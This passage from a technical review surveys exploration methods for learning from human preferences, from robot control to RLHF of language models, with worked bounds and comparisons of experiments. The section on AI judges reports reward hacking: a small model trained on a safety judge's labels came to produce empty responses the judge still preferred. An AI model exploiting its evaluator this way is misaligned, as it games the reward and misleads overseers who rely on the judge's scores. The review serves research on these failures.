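Hu and colleagues also do not argue against an exploratory first phase, since PEBBLE, SURF and QPA all began with 9,000 steps of it. They support exploring the environment, but distinguish this from exploring through the choice of questions. SAC rewards some randomness in the policy's actions, and QPA did worse when they removed that reward.

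### Better behaviour that the policy never tries

The case for recent clips rests partly on a bound on value error. If the reward estimate is wrong by at most ε on average over the states that the policy visits, the estimated value of the policy's actions is wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, plus the error from training the value network. At γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can become a value error of 1, so accuracy near the current policy is important. However, the bound only covers how well the learner evaluates its current policy and doesn't show whether a better one exists.

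We can see what is missing by splitting up the suboptimality. Let π* be the best policy, π̂ the policy that looks best under the reward estimate, and V̂ the estimated value. Then

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because the learner rates π̂ at least as highly as π*. The last bracket is the amount by which the learner overrates its own policy, and labels on recent clips reduce it. The first bracket is the amount by which the learner underrates the best policy, and labels on recent clips may not reduce it at all if the two policies behave very differently.

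In the first section's example, the learner underrates the hard push that rescues a falling pole. Suppose it therefore estimates the best policy's value at 6 when the true value is 10. If it correctly estimates its own policy's value at 7, it loses 3 compared with the best policy.

An initial exploration phase might produce that push, but QPA can query it only briefly. On Walker-walk, QPA makes ten queries every 20 episodes, drawn from the last ten episodes. All the exploratory clips have left the pool by the second round of queries, so at most ten of the 100 labels can concern them. PEBBLE could still select these clips later, as long as they remain in its selection pool.

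The benchmarks favor a learner that stays close to its current policy, because the true reward usually rises gradually, for example with forward speed, so small improvements lead in the right direction. B-Pref excludes tasks with sparse rewards because they raise separate problems of exploration. Even with a gradual reward, choosing recent clips isn't always enough. On Humanoid-stand with 5,000 labels, none of the three methods reached a fifth of SAC's reward.

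A mixture of the two kinds of question may work best. Cercola and colleagues varied the balance between comparing strong candidates and comparing those with the most uncertain outcome, and an equal mixture needed the fewest labels. They tested this on a mathematical function of two variables, not a control task. Every comparison also included a candidate that the learner predicted would be good, so even the most exploratory setting was not pure exploration.

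### Pretraining for many tasks

Recent work still uses PEBBLE's first phase, unsupervised pretraining. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, for example, pretrains its drone this way before collecting any preference labels. Other work pretrains much more extensively so that one model can serve many tasks.

Behavioural foundation models come closest to the original idea of exploring once and planning for any reward later. They learn from trajectories without rewards. As *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains, they represent each reward as r(s) = ⟨φ(s), z⟩, where φ(s) is a list of learned features and z is a list of weights. They learn a policy for every z. To use the model, an engineer supplies some states with numeric rewards and fits z by least squares. If the features can express the true reward exactly, the fit recovers it and the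 corresponding policy is optimal. Otherwise, according to *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), the model returns the policy for the closest reward it can express.

This is the linear reward of the earlier sections, except that the features are learned. In principle, we could therefore fit z to preference labels by logistic regression, and the number of labels needed would depend on the number of features. A behavioural foundation model might also reduce the computation needed for random-reward exploration, because it already has a policy for any weights we draw, whereas RPO calls its RL oracle in every round. However, these policies would be only approximately optimal, and errors in the features would affect both exploration and the final choice.

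These models usually need numeric rewards at the start of a new task. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that this leaves out the search for rewards, and propose using the model's own policies to explore. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a further limit, that the models adapt to new rewards but not to new environments. For example, a model trained on one cart and pole might fail with a longer pole.

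World models, which predict the next state, offer another way to reuse reward-free data. *RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to correct such a model, so annotators judge which prediction is more accurate, not which behaviour is better. Learning the transitions from preferences alone took about a million labels to match learning from 1,000 recorded transitions, which supports learning them without an annotator, as REGIME does. When the model was already pretrained, 1,600 labels were enough to reduce its errors.

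Three other recent methods sound similar but don't explore without feedback. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) calls its approach reward-free because it uses preferences instead of numeric rewards, even during pretraining. *PrefO2O* (2026) learns from preference labels on earlier tasks and then needs no new human labels for a related task. *FLoRA* (2025) starts with an existing reward model and adjusts the style of the robot's behaviour, often with fewer than 100 labels.

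| Method | Starting point | Feedback on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Short exploration without a reward | 400 to 1,400 labels for walking and running |
| Behavioural foundation models | Trajectories without a reward | States with numeric rewards |
| *RENEW* | Pretrained world model | 1,600 labels on predictions |
| *PrefO2O* | Preference labels on other tasks | No new human labels |
| *FLoRA* | Existing reward model | Often fewer than 100 labels |

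Of the methods in the table, only PEBBLE explores without a reward and then learns the task itself from preferences. The newer methods start with more knowledge and solve different problems, so the label counts don't measure progress since 2021. PEBBLE needed only 50 human labels to teach a cart to swing its pole and another 50 to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip.

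## Exploration when the policy is a language model

Unlike a robot, which has to move before anyone can judge its movements, a language model can draft responses that nobody reads. If we treat a whole response as one action, there are also no transitions to learn, so the first phase of REGIME becomes unnecessary. The learner can write 16 responses to a prompt, consider all 120 pairs and ask for a label on one pair, so the other 14 responses require only computing time.

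A pretrained model also varies its answers from the start. In the cart-pole task, a random policy drops the pole every time, whereas two drafts from a language model may reach different conclusions. Ordinary sampling therefore gives annotators different responses to compare, but it doesn't help find responses that the model almost never writes. If an excellent response has a probability of one in a million, the chance that 16 drafts include it is 0.0016%.

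### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Most methods for language models do not maximize reward alone. They maximize

J(π) = V(π) − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where V(π) is the policy's true value, π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own responses y. It is zero for the starting model and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model rarely gives. For any reward r, the policy with the highest objective is

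π_r(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the excellent response has a reward of 1 and every other response has a reward of 0. If the excellent response never appears in the learner's data, every observed reward is 0, so the data give no reason to change the starting model. The table compares the starting model with the best policy.

| β | How often the best policy gives the excellent response | Objective lost by never finding it |
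|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.00003 |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.31 |
| 0.02 | Almost always | 0.72 |

Exploring gains little when the penalty is strong, because even a learner that knew about the response would rarely use it. If the penalty is weak, a learner that misses the response gives up a lot of reward. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites values of β of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The values in the table are not directly comparable, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards.

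### Judges that replace people

No simulator has a built-in reward for good advice, as the cart-pole simulator does for its task, so experimenters usually treat a stronger model as the ground truth. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The model scores both responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference in scores into a probability, which is used to choose the preferred response at random. The same reward model is later used to evaluate the trained policy.

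This measures how well a learner recovers the judge's preferences. The judge is an estimate of what people want, so a policy can also score well by exploiting the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, with labels from Beaver-7B, a safety reward model. The average response shrank from 206 characters to none, and after 500 training steps all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still preferred the trained model to the starting model more than 70% of the time. Another model, trained with a weaker judge, answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about an election.

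Tests that don't involve the judge can reveal such a collapse, so Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. A milder bias in the judge, such as a preference for long or confident answers, might not affect benchmark scores. Better exploration could make the problem worse, because a learner that searches more widely is more likely to find responses that the judge overrates.

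### Optimistic bonuses

Optimistic methods choose the reward estimate that maximizes

log-likelihood of the labels + α·J*(r),

where α is the strength of the bonus. J*(r) is the highest objective that any policy could achieve under the reward r, minus the average reward of a calibration policy. The subtraction is necessary because adding the same constant to every reward would otherwise increase the bonus without affecting the fit to the labels.

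Substituting the formula for π_r shows what the bonus does:

J*(r) = −β × the average of log(π_r(y)/π₀(y)) over the calibration policy's responses.

The bonus therefore grows when the new policy makes the calibration policy's responses less likely. XPO, from Xie and colleagues, corresponds to using the starting model as the calibration policy. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and β is 0.1. Raising the estimated reward of the unusual answer by 0.2 gives a bonus of 0.029, while lowering it by 0.2 gives 0.011. The learner therefore tends to overrate the unusual answer until the labels show that it is worse.

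The bonus formula contains no measure of uncertainty. The learner gives up an optimistic estimate only when it fits the labels badly, so uncertainty matters only through the likelihood. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit measure because a policy may otherwise abandon a promising kind of response after a few unfavorable labels. Its method, DEPO, computes features from the language model's last layer and adds a bonus proportional to √(xᵀV⁻¹x), where x is the feature difference and V is the design matrix.

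To save computation, DEPO applies this bonus only to stored pairs. The extra term is σ(u + b), where u is β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) for a stored response y. Since b does not depend on the policy, it affects training only by changing the slope of the sigmoid. If the policy has already made a response much less likely, so that u is −2, a bonus of 1 raises the slope from 0.105 to 0.197 and nearly doubles the push to restore the response. (The full bonus would lower the probability of y instead, so the printed term may have the wrong sign. With the opposite sign, the same bonus would more than halve the push against the response, which also protects it.)

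The theory behind DEPO introduces a diversity condition, which requires each new comparison to test every direction in feature space by at least a fixed amount in expectation. This assumes much of what exploration is supposed to achieve. Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO consistently outperformed strong baselines, but its responses come from policies trained for high estimated reward, so the result is evidence for optimism and not for pure exploration.

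### When optimism asks the wrong question

Li and Yan argue that optimistic methods can identify an important uncertainty and then collect comparisons that don't reduce it. Their first example uses VPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and uses a fixed calibration policy. There are three possible responses. Response A has a reward of 1, while B and C have a reward of 0. The starting model gives each response with probability 1/3, and the calibration policy always gives A.

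If A doesn't appear in the first comparison, the labels only compare B with C. They don't show how either compares with A, so optimism sets A's reward to the minimum and the reward of B or C to the maximum. The new policy almost never produces A, so the next comparison is again between B and C, and collecting more labels this way still doesn't show how A compares with the others.

With probability at least 16%, every later policy falls at least ½ short of the best objective until round ½·exp(R/β), where R is the largest reward the learner considers possible. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds. The problem would be easy without the bonus. If the learner drew its first ten pairs from the starting model, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one pair compared A with another response.

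One remedy is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that the comparison tests the uncertainty behind the bonus. XPO does this with the starting model. In the second example, the starting model almost always gives a response with a reward of 0, and gives each of the other two, with rewards of R and R − 2, once in M attempts. Both beat the usual response almost every time, so the learner rates them equally and uses them equally often. Chen and colleagues replace the opponent in stages because of this same weakness.

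For R = 10, M = 10,000 and β = 0.1, such a policy falls 0.93 short of the best objective. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 1/64, a shortfall of at least 0.01 lasts for 10,000 rounds. These bounds do not establish whether most runs fail, but they rule out a good guarantee for the average run.

Their own algorithm updates the calibration policy in every round:

1. Draw one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy.
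2. Ask the annotator which is better.
3. Fit the reward to all the labels, with a bonus calibrated on the current policy.
4. Train the next policy on this reward and repeat.

In the first example, if the current policy produces only B and C, the bonus now favours making them less likely. The next policy therefore produces A, and the learner compares it with B or C. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also compare each new policy with the previous one, but choose it using random rewards instead of a bonus.

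Li and Yan prove that cumulative regret, measured by the objective J, grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)) over T rounds, with other factors polynomial in R and the number of possible responses. Bounds for earlier methods grow as √T but contain factors exponential in R/β. The new rate approaches √T as β approaches zero. At this rate, halving the average regret takes about four times as many labels when β is near zero, 4.3 times as many at β = 0.1, and eight times as many at β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that any method without the exponential factors must have a slower rate than √T.

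The bound also depends on how well the starting model agrees with people. If the model gives a strongly preferred response at least 1/M times as often as the worse one, the bound contains a factor of M^β. For M = 10,000 and β = 0.1, this factor is only about 2.5. The second example, by contrast, implies that regret under XPO's sampling method is at least proportional to M.

The analysis covers a single prompt and treats responses as unrelated to each other. When β is near zero, the bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses and R = 1, an average regret of 0.1 would take on the order of 10¹⁴ labels, and a language model can produce far more than 1,000 responses. The examples are therefore more useful than the bound, because they identify a flaw that a designer can check for in any optimistic method.

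### When ordinary sampling is enough

The learner could also omit the bonus. In greedy sampling, it fits the reward, trains a policy to maximize the estimated reward minus the KL penalty, and draws both responses from that policy. A strong penalty makes this work.

First, the penalty keeps the policy's probability above zero for every response that the starting model can give. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policies for any two reward functions assign probabilities to each response that differ by at most a factor of exp(2R/β). For R = 1 and β = 1, that factor is 7.4, so the labels that the learner collects while its reward estimate is wrong still cover the best policy's responses. For β = 0.1, the factor is 485 million, and the guarantee is useless.

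Second, the penalty limits how much small errors in the estimated reward reduce the objective. A policy π falls short of the best policy π* by exactly β·KL(π ‖ π*). If the reward errors are small compared with β, this shortfall is approximately the variance of the errors divided by 2β, so halving the errors reduces it to a quarter. If the variance falls in proportion to 1/t after t labels, the cumulative regret over T labels grows only as log T.

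This argument holds only if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward class contains the true reward, and β isn't small compared with the range of rewards. The logarithmic rate doesn't contradict the examples of Xie and colleagues or of Li and Yan, because its constant can grow exponentially in R/β, which is large in their examples.

The result also depends on measuring success by J. In the table above, a learner with β = 0.1 loses only 0.002 by never finding the excellent response, and greedy sampling succeeds only because the penalty makes that response hardly worth using. But a policy that always gave the response would have a true value of 1, compared with one millionth for the starting model.

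When β is small, the argument for greedy sampling depends instead on the starting model. If that model already gives a good response one time in ten, the learner will soon see one whatever the penalty is. Oh and colleagues similarly hypothesize that responses from the current policy are already varied enough for random pairs to work well. Experiments are needed to determine whether this is true for real language models.

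### A tenfold saving in labels

Asghari and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one label for each. They compared four methods:

- Offline RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the starting model, then trains a policy.
- Periodic RLHF starts again after every 25,600 labels and draws new responses from its latest policy.
- Online RLHF updates the reward estimate and the policy after every 64 labels. It drafts 16 responses to each prompt and asks about a random pair.
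- Information-directed exploration does the same but asks about the most uncertain pair.

The last method adds 100 small networks to the reward model to measure uncertainty, and selects the pair of responses for which the networks' predicted preferences vary most. For a prompt about whether a remark on water intake was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral". The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

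With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model to the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. It measures the policy a developer could release after a given number of labels, not the quality of the responses shown during training. This is not pure exploration, because although the method selects pairs only for information, the responses in them come from a policy trained for high estimated reward.

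The tenfold reduction is relative to offline RLHF, so it includes the benefit of updating the policy during collection. The online methods also train the policy on the drafts with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, while the offline method uses random drafts. Asghari and colleagues also add a small positive constant to each training signal, without which the performance of online training eventually collapsed. Comparing the two online methods isolates the effect of the choice of question. They report a large gain there too, but show it only as a curve.

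They also predict that a million labels used online will eventually be as effective as a billion used offline. This prediction extends the online curve to five times the number of labels in the experiment and the offline curve to 5,000 times that number. Both curves come from a two-parameter formula, so the thousandfold figure is much less certain than the tenfold one.

### Good for the reward model, bad for the policy

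*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of pure exploration. The responses come from 30 existing language models, so the policy being trained does not affect which responses are available. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a selection rule picks two of the 30 responses, and a large language model labels them by scoring their truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and adherence to instructions.

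The rules differ in what they look for:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose preference is most uncertain, whatever the estimated rewards are.
- Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws two random versions of the reward estimate and picks the best response under each.
- DRTS also draws two versions, but picks the best response under one and the worst under the other.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in reward.

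InfoMax is pure exploration guided by the labels, which is the borderline case in our earlier classification. DTS favours responses with high estimated reward, while DRTS does so for only one of its two responses.

Melikidze and colleagues then used each set of labels to train a new reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy score averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, factual accuracy and general quality.

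| Selection rule | Gain in policy score | Gain in reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DeltaQwen | 13.7 | 10.0 |

(DeltaQwen needs no labels. It always pairs a large Qwen model with a small one and assumes that the large one is better.)

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By this standard, InfoMax did about as well as random selection for the reward model and clearly worse for the policy. DeltaQwen produced the best policy but the worst reward model. A good reward model and a good policy therefore seem to require different data, at least when DPO trains the policy.

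This is less surprising given how DPO uses a label. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, so the preferred response also serves as an example for the policy to imitate. If both responses are poor, the label can be informative about the reward even though the preferred response is a bad example. Melikidze and colleagues also think that a large difference in quality gives a clearer training signal, whereas DTS often compares two strong answers.

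With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels led to better policies than 60,000 labels on random pairs. This reduces annotation but not computing time, because all 30 models still have to answer every prompt. The advantage depends partly on DPO. With two other training methods, IPO and SimPO, random selection and DTS did much better than with DPO, but only with large data sets. DeltaQwen did much worse with IPO and SimPO than with DPO.

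### Random pairs are hard to beat

Oh and colleagues trained models with online DPO on either random pairs of responses or pairs chosen by Active Preference Learning (APL), and found little benefit from APL. They drew all the responses from the policy being trained. They tested four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, used 10,000 examples for each task, and repeated most runs with three random seeds.

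APL first selects the prompts for which the policy's responses vary most. From the responses to those prompts, it picks the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. It therefore chooses prompts for uncertainty, but then prefers comparisons whose outcome the model predicts with high confidence. The responses also come from a policy trained for high estimated reward, so APL is not pure exploration either.

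In tests of harmlessness with three models and four judges, APL had a higher average win rate than random pairs in six of twelve cases. It was ahead in five of the six cases judged by Beaver-7B or DeBERTa, a deliberately weak judge, but in one of the six judged by Skywork, a stronger reward model, or GPT-5-mini. Its largest loss was for Qwen3-1.7B under GPT-5-mini, where its win rate was 66.4%, compared with 85.1% for random pairs.

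Some of APL's gains came from avoiding collapse. With Beaver-7B as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.55 percentage points on the benchmarks when it trained on random pairs, and gained 0.06 with APL. The standard deviation with random pairs was 15.9 points, which suggests that one of the three runs failed badly. The other models benefited less consistently. APL also took 181 seconds for each cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time is hard to justify when an AI judge supplies the labels, but it might be acceptable if a doctor had to provide each one.

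The experiment tests only one active rule, APL, which does not choose the pairs whose labels are most uncertain. The results are therefore good evidence against APL but only weak evidence against information-directed selection.

### Choosing close calls

Zhao and Jun tested their method of favoring near-ties on Anthropic's human comparisons. They kept a small Gemma model frozen and fitted only a linear reward on top of it. Their practical rule scores each pair by the half-width of the interval for its reward gap minus the size of the estimated gap. In the earlier example, the pair with the interval from 1 to 5 scores −1 and the pair with the interval from −0.2 to 0.4 scores 0.2, so the learner starts with the pair that scores 0.2.

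The rule can save many labels when only a few pairs are difficult. Suppose each of d pairs depends on its own weight, and all the reward gaps are 1 except one small gap of ε. A rule based only on uncertainty keeps sampling every pair and needs about d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's rule stops sampling the easy pairs and needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

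On the human comparisons, the rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well at first but improved slowly after that. Choosing the pair with the smallest estimated gap was slow at first but eventually almost caught up. That simpler rule failed in a synthetic test with 40 difficult pairs that all differed in nearly the same direction, because it kept selecting those pairs and so gathered little information about the rest.

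The selection is pure exploration over a fixed set of pairs, and the main measure is the accuracy of the reward estimate. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy, but they used the estimated reward to choose the best of eight responses from another language model. Two separate reward models judged the choices. Their selection rule had the highest average score at all three label budgets, but some of the differences were within the margin of error. The gain over D-optimal design was the smallest.

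### Why the results disagree

The next table compares the experiments that chose pairs for labelling.

| Method | Source of responses | Preferred pair | Result compared with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed exploration (Asghari and colleagues) | Policy in training | Most uncertain preference | Better policy |
| InfoMax (Melikidze and colleagues) | 30 fixed models | Most uncertain preference | Similar reward model, worse policy |
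| DRTS and DeltaUCB (Melikidze and colleagues) | 30 fixed models | Large difference in reward | Better reward model and policy |
| APL (Oh and colleagues) | Policy in training | Large estimated difference | No consistent gain in the policy |
| Greedy near-tie rule (Zhao and Jun) | Fixed data set | Most uncertain winner | Better reward model |

Selection helped with responses from the policy in training in one experiment but not in another, so the source of the responses doesn't explain the pattern on its own. A very varied set of responses also did not help InfoMax.

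The label budget is not a sufficient explanation either. Asghari and colleagues found that their method's advantage grew with the number of labels, so 10,000 examples may have been too few for APL to show a benefit. But DRTS and DeltaUCB already had a large lead with that many examples, and having too few labels would not explain why APL lost by 19 points in one case.

APL won five of six comparisons with one judge but only one of six with another, so the choice of judge clearly matters. Asghari and colleagues used a single judge for both labels and scores, so we don't know whether their result would hold with a different one. Melikidze and colleagues evaluated their policies mostly on separate benchmarks, so their result is harder to attribute to errors in the judge.

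Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to a learner that never updates its policy during collection. Oh and colleagues compare APL with random pairs from a policy that keeps improving, a much stronger baseline. Both results could be true if most of the saving came from online training.

InfoMax and information-directed exploration select pairs in almost the same way, using a collection of small networks to find the pair whose preference is most uncertain. Yet information-directed exploration led to a better policy than random pairs did, while InfoMax led to a worse one. A likely reason is that the labels are used differently. Asghari and colleagues fit a reward model to the labels and use it to train the policy on new responses, so a label on two bad responses can still improve the policy. InfoMax was used with DPO, which trains the policy directly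 on the labelled pairs.

This explanation also fits the other results. Zhao and Jun's rule helped when a reward model chose the final response, and APL, which was used with DPO, gave no consistent gain. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question. A direct test would be to fit a reward model to the labels that InfoMax collected from the 30 models, then train a policy on that reward. If that policy beat one trained in the same way on random pairs, the poor result for InfoMax would be due to DPO and not to pure exploration.
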